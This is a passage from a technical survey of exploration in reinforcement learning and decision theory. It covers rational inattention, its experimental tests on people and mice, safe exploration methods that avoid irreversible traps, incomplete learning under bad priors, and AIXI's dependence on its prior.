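Here pᵢ is how often the agent takes action i, averaged over all the worlds it considers possible. If these frequencies are all equal, the formula is the logit rule, which economists have long used to describe noisy choices. Otherwise, the frequencies tilt the choice towards actions that looked good beforehand, more strongly as λ rises. The agent also picks the frequencies, to maximize the expected value of λ ln Σⱼ pⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ).

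Suppose the agent faces the two-option example as a single choice and can study the unknown option first. If p is the frequency with which it takes the unknown option, raising p above zero is worthwhile only if

0.1 e^(4/λ) + 0.9 e^(−6/λ) > 1.

The 4 is the gain from taking the unknown option when it pays 10, and the 6 is the loss from taking it when it pays 0. The condition holds for λ below about 1.76. Above that, the agent attends to nothing and takes the known option.

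| Price per nat, λ | Takes the unknown option if it pays 10 | Takes it if it pays 0 | Information used, in nats | Expected reward before the cost | After the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | almost never | 0.322 | 6.40 | 6.24 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.02% | 0.240 | 6.33 | 6.09 |
| 1.5 | 34% | 0.07% | 0.082 | 6.13 | 6.01 |
| 2 | never | never | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A complete inspection takes 0.325 nats and is worth 0.4, so its net value is positive only if λ is below 1.23. When λ is between 1.23 and 1.76, the agent does best with a partial inspection that often misses the better option. How much the agent should inspect depends on λ relative to the payoffs. If it had to keep its choice for 14 rounds, every payoff would be 14 times as large, and it would gather some information at any λ below about 24.6.

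With λ = 1, the agent ends up giving the better world a probability of 0.998 or 0.018, depending on the signal. If its prior changes from 0.1 to 0.3, say, these two probabilities stay the same and only the frequency of each signal changes. If the prior is below 0.018 or above 0.998, the agent doesn't look.

### Attention over time

Most agents choose repeatedly in a world that changes, and what they learn now affects what they need to learn later. In *Rational Inattention Dynamics*, Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2016) solved a general version of this problem, in which the agent also gets free signals, such as its own reward, that may depend on its actions.

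Their method replaces the problem with an easier one that has the same solution. The agent first picks a default rule, which fixes how often it takes each action regardless of the state of the world. It then sees the state at no cost, but departing from the default has a cost. In the two-option example with λ = 1, the default is to take the unknown option with probability 0.083. Raising this probability to 0.83 in the better world costs 1.63, and lowering it to almost zero in the worse world costs 0.086. The average cost, weighted by the prior, is 0.24, the same as the cost of information in the table. The original problem is hard mainly because the agent's later beliefs depend on what it chose to learn earlier, and the easier problem removes this obstacle.

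The solution is again a tilted logit rule, but the tilt now depends on the agent's past actions. If the world changes slowly, the agent's last action helps it choose well now with little new information, so it tends to repeat that action. To an observer, this looks like habit or a switching cost. In a two-period version, the agent may study carefully in the first period, because it can use the information twice, and then never switch.

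Free information can also make an agent's actions less accurate. An agent that expects free signals later gathers less information now, which sometimes lowers its overall precision. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the agent is still better off once we count the effort it saves.

### Learning something simpler

In reinforcement learning, the same mathematics can determine what an agent tries to learn. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues review this work in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023). They assume the agent updates its beliefs perfectly and that the cost arises when it uses them. The agent maximizes expected reward minus λ times the mutual information between the world it imagines and the action it takes.

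To find the right rule, the agent uses the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which engineers developed to study data compression. The agent samples possible worlds from its posterior and starts with equal probabilities for all actions in each world. It then averages each action's probability across the worlds. Next, it resets the probability of each action in each world to that average times e^(U/λ), where U is the action's reward in that world, and rescales so that each world's probabilities add up to 1. After repeating these two steps many times, it picks one of the sampled worlds at random and chooses an action according to that world's probabilities.

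The second step is the choice rule of Matějka and McKay. When λ is close to zero, the result is Thompson sampling, so the agent in the two-option example tries the unknown option with probability 0.1. That probability falls to 0.083 when λ = 1 and is zero when λ is above 1.76. The agent explores less as λ, the cost of using its beliefs, rises.

Arumugam and colleagues simulated this procedure with three arms whose expected rewards were −1, 0 and 1. As λ rose, the agent first behaved like Thompson sampling, then stopped choosing the worst arm, and then the middle one. At still higher values of λ, it began to choose at random. The random choice must come from stopping the calculation early, because always taking the best-looking arm uses no information and earns more than choosing at random. With a high λ, each repetition of the calculation barely moves the probabilities away from their equal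 starting values. In the two-option example with λ = 100, the agent would still try the unknown option with probability 0.38 after ten repetitions.

The greater benefit comes from settling for an option that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. Suppose a million arms have fixed rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. Finding the best arm may mean trying all of them, but finding one that yields more than 0.99 takes about 100 tries. Identifying the best arm takes 13.8 nats of information, while identifying the first one above 0.99 takes 5.6.

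Arumugam and Van Roy, in *Deciding What to Model*, extend this to MDPs. They consider an environment of many small MDPs running in parallel, where rewards in the nth are at most 1/n. An agent using Thompson sampling keeps trying to learn all of them, although most add little reward. Their alternative is to find a simplified model that keeps as little information about the true environment as possible while keeping the average error in predicted value below a chosen limit. Before each episode, the agent samples an environment from its posterior, simplifies it, and follows the best policy for the simplified version.

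The regret bound follows the same reasoning as the one for IDS. If R is the information needed to identify the target, and the target earns ε less per round than the best policy, then for a target fixed at the start

expected total regret ≤ √( Ψ̄ × R × T ) + εT,

where Ψ̄ is now the average information ratio for learning about the target. A simpler target makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Arumugam and Van Roy prove a bound for any problem with episodes of fixed length, and they state it in two ways. One starts from an acceptable loss and finds the simplest model that achieves it. The other starts from a limit on the agent's capacity and finds the best model within it. If the agent has enough time, the second term eventually dominates, so satisficing pays only when learning the best policy would take too long.

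This method requires planning in a complete model, which is hard in large environments. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by representing uncertainty about the value of each action and running the Blahut-Arimoto steps separately for each state the agent visits. In simple experiments, the same algorithm produced behavior ranging from rough to optimal, depending on the setting that trades reward against information. However, someone has to tune that setting for each problem, and every decision takes more computation than with ordinary Thompson sampling.

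Economists can also use such agents to model people. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Simulations Using Rationally Inattentive Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) simulated a manager and the agents who work for her, with a separate cost of attention for each source of information. When they raised the manager's cost of attention, the other agents increased their actions to compensate. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (2022), which uses the same method, cautions that rational inattention doesn't cover every kind of human irrationality.

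### Why entropy?

All these results depend on measuring the cost of attention by mutual information. One justification is that if an agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each, the expected number of questions it needs is roughly proportional to the mutual information. The measure is also convenient because learning something costs the same whether it happens all at once or in several steps, so the timing of the agent's learning depends only on the decisions it faces.

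Hébert and Woodford (2017), in *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling*, doubt that mutual information is a suitable measure for attention. The theorems that make it central to communications engineering assume that a sender can encode a long series of messages together, but a person usually has to act on each situation as it comes. Mutual information also doesn't depend on how similar two states are. Suppose people look at 100 red and blue balls and have to tell which color is more common. They are much more accurate when 98 of the balls are red than when 51 are. If the cost of attention were proportional to mutual information, they should be equally accurate in both cases, because the reward is the same.

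Hébert and Woodford derive the cost of information from how people gather evidence, in small pieces until they are sure enough to act. One assumption about the cost of each piece leads to mutual information, but other assumptions lead to other measures. Hébert and Woodford prefer to group similar states into neighborhoods and assign a higher cost to telling apart states in the same neighborhood. When the states lie along a line, this can give a cost proportional to the average Fisher information, which measures how sharply a signal responds to a small change in the state. Like the mutual information cost, it has only one free parameter.

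*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that a rationally inattentive agent's choices can also take many forms besides the logit, depending on how the cost of information is measured.

### Tests on people and mice

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) reports four experiments in which students looked at 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose between bets on the number of red ones. They had no time limit, so they could have been right every time by counting, but very few did so.

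The first experiment tested whether people choose how much attention to give a task. There were either 49 or 51 red balls. A safe option gave 50 points in both cases, while a second option gave, for example, 40 points in one case and 55 in the other. With so little at stake, students had hardly any reason to look closely. The experimenters then added a third option worth 100 points in one case and nothing in the other, which made looking worthwhile. Some students who looked discovered that the second option was the best, so adding the third made the second more popular. This can't happen if people's attention is fixed or if they just choose with some randomness.

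In the second experiment, a correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added to the chance of winning $40. The behavior of 81% of the students was consistent with some cost of attention, meaning they used their information sensibly and didn't get significantly less accurate as the reward rose. An entropy cost makes the much more specific prediction that the logarithm of the odds of being right rises in proportion to the reward. A student who is right 55% of the time for 5 points should then be right 83% of the time for 40 points and 98% for 95. The students typically responded less strongly than this.

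The third experiment varied the prior probability of the two cases from 0.5 to 0.85. Under an entropy cost, people's beliefs after looking should stay the same until the prior is so extreme that looking is no longer worthwhile. The evidence for this was mixed, though the students took the prior into account reasonably well. In the fourth experiment, the number of red balls could take between 8 and 20 different values, centered on 50. As Hébert and Woodford had argued, the students were more accurate when the number was further from 50, even though the reward was the same. The published version, Dean and Neligh (2023), reports that the best fit is a more general cost that allows a more flexible response to incentives and makes some states harder to tell apart than others.

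A different kind of task suggests that the cost rises faster than the amount of information. In *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) showed people one image at a time and asked them to press a key. Each image had its own best key. Pressing the same key every time takes no information about the image, while using a different key for each of four images takes 2 bits. The experimenters measured how much information people's choices carried and fitted three models of its cost. The table gives each model's accuracy in predicting people's behavior.

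| What varied | Participants | No mental cost | Cost proportional to information | Cost with a squared term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause between images | 97 | −403.7 | 133.9 | 161.8 |
| Number of images: 2, 4 or 6 | 99 | −417.6 | −141.6 | −104.8 |
| Number of images: 2, 6 or 7 | 153 | −862.0 | −256.3 | −222.4 |
| Size of the reward | 119 | −520.4 | −276.1 | −149.3 |

People used less information than would have maximized their earnings, and the model with a squared term fitted best every time, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance. In the last experiment, the smaller reward was only 0.025 cents, too little to justify any effort, but people still tried. To fit the data, the researchers had to assume that a correct answer felt worth 75% as much as it did when it paid 2.5 cents.

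A squared term in the cost would make each extra unit of information cost more than the last, which could also explain why Dean and Neligh's students responded weakly to higher rewards. Matějka and McKay's choice rule would keep its form within any one problem, with λ replaced by the cost of the last unit. But the squared term doesn't make 51 red balls harder to recognize than 60, because that requires a cost that depends on how similar the states are.

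Mice also direct their attention to where it earns more reward. In *Rational inattention in mice*, Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022) trained seven mice to look at two striped patterns and turn a wheel to select the more vertical one, for a reward of milkshake. In one condition, all correct choices earned the same amount. In another, correct choices of more vertical patterns earned more, and in a third, correct choices of more horizontal ones did. The frequency of each pattern was the same in all three conditions, and near-horizontal patterns were the most common.

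The mice became relatively more precise about the angles that earned more. Calculations using average values fitted to the mice showed that allocating attention as if in a different condition could lose 10% to 20% of the reward. In all three conditions, the mice were less precise about the common horizontal patterns than about those closer to vertical. The model accounts for this apparent mistake once it includes noise in the brain. A model that chose its precision to maximize reward minus effort predicted the animals' choices better than one with the same precision for all angles. This result supports rational inattention in general but not the entropy cost, because effort in the model depended on average precision, which is closer to the energy that neurons use.

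### Exploring with limited memory

An agent also needs memory to store its method of exploring. In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) trained neural networks on many bandit problems so that each network learned a general way of exploring. They limited the amount of information needed to store each network's weights and looked at how the limit changed the network's behavior.

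Networks limited to 100 nats or less chose noisily, mildly preferring the arm with the higher average so far. Above 100 nats, they behaved more and more like Thompson sampling. From about 1,000 nats, they also began to favor uncertain arms, as an optimistic agent does. One objective with different amounts of memory can therefore produce strategies that researchers usually treat as competing.

Binz and Schulz compared the networks with 44 people who had each played 20 bandit problems of ten rounds. Their model was the best fit for 32 of them. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, its total was 5,563, compared with 6,159 for a mixture of optimism, Thompson sampling and noisy choice.

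Smaller networks, which have less memory, also resembled people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in decisions, in a well-known gambling task. Two arms in the task pay 100 each time but lose 125 on average in penalties, and two others pay 50 but lose only 25. Healthy people learn to prefer the second pair, while patients with this damage keep choosing the first. The smaller networks also chose the first pair more often. In another task, larger networks deliberately explored uncertain options more when they had more rounds left, but did not explore more at random. The same change occurs as people go through adolescence. These similarities in overall behavior don't establish that brain damage or age affects behavior by changing how much memory a person has for exploring.

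## The case for exploring only where mistakes can be undone

In the versions of the two-option example so far, the agent could always go back to the known option after a bad try. According to the fifth view, an agent should not run some experiments that don't allow a return, even if their expected value is positive.

### A try that commits the agent

Suppose that taking the unknown option once means keeping it forever. If it pays 10 with probability p, it yields an average of 10p per round, compared with 6 from the known option. The agent should therefore take it only if p is above 0.6. The discount factor makes no difference, because the comparison is the same in every round. If the agent can return freely, trying is better when

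p > 6 / (10 + 4γ/(1 − γ)).

This threshold is about 0.07 at γ = 0.95 and 0.015 at γ = 0.99, so a longer future makes a reversible experiment easier to justify, but not an irreversible one. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the known option is worth 120, a try with free return is worth 122.6, and a try that commits the agent is worth 20.

Trying the unknown option reveals the same fact in both cases. But as Good's proof shows, information is valuable because the agent can choose a different act for each result. Once the agent has committed, it has only one act left, so the information is worth nothing. An inspection before the commitment would still be worth 8, because the agent could then take the unknown option only if its reward is 10.

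Many real cases lie between fully reversible and irreversible. Suppose an agent that finds a reward of 0 gets back to the known option with probability q and otherwise receives 0 forever. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, trying the unknown option has an expected value of 20 + 102.6q, so it is worthwhile only if q is above 0.975.

### How traps defeat ordinary exploration

Most proofs that an exploration method works assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe such an environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and point out that most physical systems don't satisfy the assumption. For instance, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover on its own.

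Even small risks add up if the agent keeps taking them. If the agent falls into a trap at step t with probability εₜ, the chance that it has avoided every trap after T steps is the product of 1 − εₜ over those steps. With a steady risk of 0.1%, this chance is 37% after 1,000 steps and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. The agent has a chance of avoiding traps forever only if the risk falls fast enough. For example, if the risk at step t is 1/(t + 1)², the chance of never falling into a trap is 1/2.

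Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested how much of the damage comes from irreversibility itself. In one task, a simulated robot arm learned to move objects around a table without anyone resetting the scene. As the experimenters moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object irretrievably on the floor rose from 10% to 95%. They then added a shelf within the arm's reach, just below the edge. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended with the object lost. Agents that trained with regular resets never ended up trapped in either version.

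In a simpler navigation task, methods designed for safety or for learning without resets also got trapped more often as the trap grew. One method that plans with a learned model got trapped while exploring, but its final policy crossed the danger zone fast enough to escape. Recognizing a trap is also difficult. A common approach trains a classifier to tell whether a recording is playing forwards or backwards, on the theory that irreversible changes look wrong in reverse. But a recording of an object lying on the floor looks the same in both directions, whether or not the robot can reach the object.

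### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent to keep a way back to a home state. A policy is δ-safe if an agent that follows it and is recalled at a random time can return home with probability at least δ, averaged over the agent's beliefs about the world and over the recall time. The agent may explore with any policy that is δ-safe.

The definition has to cover the whole policy, because the same action can be safe as part of one policy and unsafe as part of another. An agent may also fail to get home even if every possible world has a way back. If the way back is on the left in half of the worlds and on the right in the other half, an agent that can't tell which world it is in may go the wrong way. The agent can't rely on its average model either. Suppose a door always opens in one world and never opens in another, and the two worlds are equally likely. In the average model,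 each push opens the door with probability 1/2, so the agent is certain to get through if it keeps pushing, but in reality it has a 1/2 chance of being locked out for good.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They plan with the average model but subtract a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do, which gives a lower bound on the chance of getting home. The agent first computes the best policy for getting home and this lower bound for every state. It then finds the policy with the highest exploration bonus among those whose average bound is at least δ. It takes one action, updates its beliefs and repeats both calculations.

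A simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km map of Mars. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
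| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 1.00 | Exploration impossible |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even a strict requirement of 0.98 more than doubled what it learned. Relaxing the requirement from 0.98 to 0.70 increased what it learned almost fivefold, while requiring certainty ruled out exploration. A rover that applied the 0.98 requirement to the average model, without the penalty, did as badly as one with no requirement.

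The requirement applies to each new plan, not to the whole mission. An agent that took 100 independent 2% risks of an accident would have only a 13% chance of having no accidents.

### Growing a safe set

The simulated rover could see terrain from a distance, but an agent that can only measure where it stands must use the places it has visited to judge whether others are safe. The usual assumption is that safety changes smoothly, so places near a very safe one are also safe.

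*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea in SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best input to an unknown function without trying inputs whose value is below a safety threshold. SafeOpt starts with a few inputs known to be safe and models the function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every input. The paper tests the algorithm on film recommendation and therapeutic electrical stimulation of the spinal cord.

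Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended this method to MDPs. Let l(s′) be the lower confidence bound on the safety of a state s′ in the current safe set. Let h be the lowest acceptable safety, and L the most that safety can change per unit of distance. The agent certifies a new state s if

l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

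for some s′ in the safe set, where d is the distance between the two states.

Suppose a rover moves along a line of positions one meter apart, with h = 0 and L = 1. Position 0 is known to be safe, and measurements are accurate to within 0.3. The true safety values at positions 0 to 4 are 2.5, 2.0, 1.4, 0.9 and −0.1, and the readings happen to match them.

| Position measured | Reading | Lower bound | Farthest position certified |
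|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3 |

The rover stops at position 3. More measurements there could raise the lower bound only to 0.9, which isn't enough to certify position 4. Stopping is correct, because position 4 is unsafe. But the rover would also have stopped if position 4 had a value of 0.2, and it would never have found any safe ground beyond it.

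A certified state can still trap the agent. The floor of a crater, for instance, may be level enough to pass a steepness test. Turchetta and colleagues therefore admit a certified state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it from the existing set and return through certified states. Among the admitted states where a good reading could certify a new state, the agent visits the one whose safety value is most uncertain. With high probability, it never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

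They tested the algorithm on a 120 by 70 meter area of Mars with a steep crater. Their simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they cautiously limited climbs to 25 degrees and set no limit for descents. The algorithm explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. A version that checked slopes but not whether the rover could get back soon got stuck, and one that checked only for a way back eventually attempted an unsafe move at the crater.

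However, the theorem doesn't cover these tests, because it requires much wider confidence intervals than they used. After 100 measurements, with an allowed failure probability of 5%, the required intervals would extend more than 360 standard deviations in each direction, even if those measurements could yield only 1 nat of information. The tests used 1.4 standard deviations. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the safe behavior on Mars, which is evidence about this terrain and these settings.

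### Cheaper methods and slippery ground

Updating a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, which is a problem for a rover with a small computer. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement then takes the same short time to process, however many came before. They prove that the agent stays safe with high probability if it starts in a safe state and knows both L and how noisy its measurements are.

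On a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, one-sixth of it unsafe, Murali and colleagues' method explored in 0.79 seconds with no violations. A method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Murali and colleagues also report nearly three times as many certified safe states for their method, but their count of 1,979 is larger than the grid's 1,600 cells, so this comparison is doubtful. Their method expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more steps to do so.

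These methods assume that the agent moves exactly as it intends, but a rover on sand may skid into a neighboring square. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires every square where a move might end to be safe. The agent must also be able to get back to its safe set from each of these squares, despite further skids. The method requires knowing the probability of each skid in advance. The version for continuous spaces doesn't require a way back, so the agent avoids immediate danger but may get stuck.

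### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

In the example with five positions, the rover's safety depends on L. If the designer sets L to 2, the rover can certify only position 1 from its first measurement. After a reading of 2.0 there, with a lower bound of 1.7, it can certify nothing more, so it never reaches positions 2 and 3. If the designer sets L to 0.5, the rover certifies every position up to and including position 4 from its first measurement, even though position 4 is unsafe.

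SafeOpt's guarantee depends on a similar number, the norm of the unknown function, which is a measure of its roughness. *PACSBO* (2024) describes the same dilemma, since too high a bound on the norm can make the agent overcautious and too low a bound can make it unsafe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) adds that programmers typically replace the confidence intervals in the proof with rules of thumb, which invalidates the guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports numerical experiments in which an invalid bound on the norm led to significant safety violations. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on such a bound.

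One remedy is a variant of SafeOpt that needs only a limit on how steeply the function can change, which an engineer may find easier to estimate. Another is to estimate the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for an algorithm that does this. But finitely many measurements can't rule out a narrow dip between them, so even an estimate from data depends on some assumption about how the function behaves between the measured points.

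### Limiting expected harm

Many researchers instead use a constrained MDP, which adds a cost to each action and sets a budget d. The cost might be 1 for each collision. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those with an expected total cost of at most d. Because cost is kept separate from reward, no amount of reward can compensate for exceeding the budget.

A limit on expected cost doesn't rule out rare disasters. A policy that has a cost of 1 in every episode and a policy that has a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 and 0 in the rest both satisfy a budget of 1. If the budget limits the chance of a fatal accident to 1% per episode, an agent still has up to a 63% chance of at least one fatal accident in 100 independent episodes.

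*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) notes that the best policy may also choose at random. Suppose that in the irreversible two-option example, the unknown option pays 10 with probability 0.7, and the agent must keep the probability of the worthless outcome to at most 0.03. The agent does best to take the unknown option with probability 0.1 and the known one otherwise, for an expected value of 122 at γ = 0.95. But if it takes the unknown option, it has a 30% chance of getting the worthless outcome.

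Many algorithms for constrained MDPs also satisfy the budget only after they finish learning, but safe exploration requires that every policy the agent uses during learning satisfy it.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start the agent with a conservative policy derived from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the conservative policy. If the total reaches the budget, the agent switches to the conservative policy instead of taking the action. Suppose the budget is 10, costs aren't discounted, and the agent has incurred a cost of 6. It can take an action with an estimated further cost of 3, but not 4.

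The agent plans its exploration in a learned model. A simulated episode ends whenever the real agent would have to fall back on a conservative policy, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would earn, so it avoids the fallback when it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes the model more accurate, which reduces the pessimism and allows the agent to do more.

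Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its expected cost budget in every episode and its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They tested the agent on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the conservative policy. It met the constraints throughout and did at least as well as any other method that also met them. In five trials with a real remote-controlled race car, it learned to reach a goal behind three tires and earned about twice the reward of the conservative policy, again within the constraints.

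The proof requires the conservative policy to have an expected cost at least as low as the optimal policy's from every state, including states the conservative policy would never reach by itself. The practical version also estimates uncertainty from disagreement among several neural networks, and the proof doesn't guarantee that this estimate is accurate.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent sample many possible models of the environment and accept a policy only if it satisfies the budget in all of them. If the policy with the highest reward wouldn't yield enough information, the agent must choose one that would. The guarantee requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the real environment. By their formula, a system with four state variables and moderate roughness could need about 490,000 samples for 95% confidence,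 though they found that far fewer were enough in practice.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026) restricts each update to using at most half of the estimated remaining safety margin. Over T updates, every policy the agent tries then stays within the safety limits with probability at least 1 − Tδ. Keeping the total risk to 1% over 1,000 updates requires δ = 0.00001.

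### Learning without resets

Methods that learn in episodes assume that someone can return the agent to its starting point. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption. The agent always has a plan that leads back to a known safe set under every model it considers plausible, but it doesn't have to go back before exploring further. It aims for a state that would be informative under at least one of these models. It learns from that state if it gets there, and if it ends up somewhere else, it learns that its model was wrong.

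In experiments with car racing and drone flight, the agent quickly approached optimal performance without violating its constraints. However, it can't discover a safe policy if every gradual path to it from the current policy passes through unsafe ones, so it may never find the best policy.

All these guarantees hold only with high probability, and each requires the agent to know something before it starts.

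| Work | Known to be safe at the start | Other assumptions | What stays within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchetta and colleagues | A connected set of states | Exact effects of actions, smooth safety values, bounded noise | Every state visited |
| Murali and colleagues | A set of states | Exact effects of actions, a limit on how fast safety changes, a known noise level | Every state visited |
| Prajapat and colleagues | A set where the agent can stay and move around | Smooth dynamics, bounded noise | Every state and action, without resets |
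| Vignola and colleagues | At least one policy, under all initially plausible dynamics | Smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise | Expected cost in each episode |
| Wendl and colleagues | A conservative policy | Smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise | Expected cost in each episode |

### The Bayesian reply

An agent that plans over its beliefs doesn't need a separate rule for traps. A trap has a low value, and the Bellman equation includes that value when evaluating every action that might lead there. In the irreversible two-option example, the Bayes-optimal policy avoids the unknown option when p is 0.1 and takes it when p is above 0.6. A safety constraint only removes policies, so it can't increase expected reward under the agent's prior. At p = 0.7 and γ = 0.95, committing to the unknown option is worth 140, while an agent that refuses all irreversible actions gets 120.

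Refusing to act can also be irreversible, since an opportunity may expire. Almost any action carries some risk, so the Mars rover couldn't explore when it had to be certain of getting home. The constraint isn't needed in an ergodic environment. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that for ergodic MDPs, a single policy eventually does as well as the optimal policy for whichever of these MDPs the agent is in.

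This reply is correct if the prior is sound, but a prior is least trustworthy when it concerns rare disasters. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the earlier agent that may fail to get back after finding 0 should try the unknown option only if the chance of failing to return is below 2.5%. If getting stuck also causes damage equivalent to a loss of 10,000, the chance must be below about 1 in 3,500. By the statistical rule of three, establishing this with 95% confidence takes about 10,500 comparable attempts without a failure. The agent can't collect this evidence safely by itself. Its record is also misleading, because an agent that is still exploring has never fallen into a trap, whatever the true risk.

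Safe exploration still requires prior knowledge. Moldovan and Abbeel use the agent's beliefs to calculate its chance of getting home, so a bad prior can make a dangerous policy look safe. Vignola and colleagues state that no policy can be certified as safe without assumptions about the structure of the unknown dynamics. But some assumptions are easier to check. Before sending a rover, an engineer can study how steeply similar terrain changes, whereas the probability of an unfamiliar kind of disaster may be little more than a guess. A constraint based on knowledge like the engineer's can protect an agent from errors in such guesses. An agent with neither kind of knowledge has to abstain or ask a mentor.

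## How much depends on the prior

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected total reward under the agent's prior, but this guarantee means little if the prior is bad. More data would often correct a bad prior, but the agent gets its data by acting, and it chooses its actions using that same prior.

### Settling on the worse option

In the two-option example with γ = 0.95, cutting the prior from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the Gittins index of the unknown option from 6.9 to about 5.1. The known option pays 6, so the agent never tries the unknown option and never finds out whether it would have paid 4 more in every round.

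Economists call this incomplete learning. In 1974 Michael Rothschild showed that a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price may settle permanently on the wrong price, even when experimenting optimally. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extended the result to discounted bandits in general.

A Bayes-optimal agent can permanently abandon a good arm even without a pessimistic prior. Suppose a known arm pays 0.6 per pull, and an unknown arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The prior over that probability is uniform, and γ = 0.9. The agent should start with the unknown arm, whose index is at least 0.63. If the first pull pays 0, the agent should drop the arm forever, because another pull wouldn't be worthwhile even if it revealed the arm's exact probability. An arm that pays 1 on 90% of pulls has a 10% chance of paying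 0 on the first, so the agent has at least a 10% chance of abandoning it.

These results depend on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites Kelly's 1981 proof that the index rule leads to complete learning when future rewards count as much as present ones. The table shows how the degree of discounting affects the two-option example.

| Discount factor γ | The agent never tries if its prior is below | Discounted loss if the option pays 10 |
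|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 0.015 | 400 |
| 0.999 | 0.0015 | 4,000 |

A more patient agent rejects fewer options without trying them, but loses more when it rejects one wrongly. Trying an option loses at most 6, so when not trying is optimal, the loss from not trying, averaged over the prior, is below 6. An agent with γ = 0.999 can therefore lose 4,000 in one possible world even though its expected loss is less than a single round's reward.

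Without discounting, an agent that has a prior of 0.05 and never tries accumulates 0.2 of expected regret per round. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for a series of Bayesian agents who each maximize only their own immediate reward. Their regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, even when averaged over a correct prior.

### AIXI

One way to try to avoid a bad prior is to give every computable environment some weight. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is Bayes-optimal under such a prior. This prior gives an environment a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, so simpler environments get more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though others can earn more in some environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly,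 so it serves as a theoretical standard.

The length of a program depends on the programming language or, more formally, the universal Turing machine. This choice matters little for prediction. A predictor with a prior based on program length makes a limited number of mistakes on any deterministic computable sequence, and changing the language changes that limit only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no similar guarantee, because the right choice of language can make it follow almost any policy.

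### The dogmatic prior

The construction starts with a policy π that a computer could carry out, such as always taking the known option. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected discounted reward per round. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior, treated as a single environment that behaves as the prior predicts on average. A second environment, ν, behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the agent first departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.

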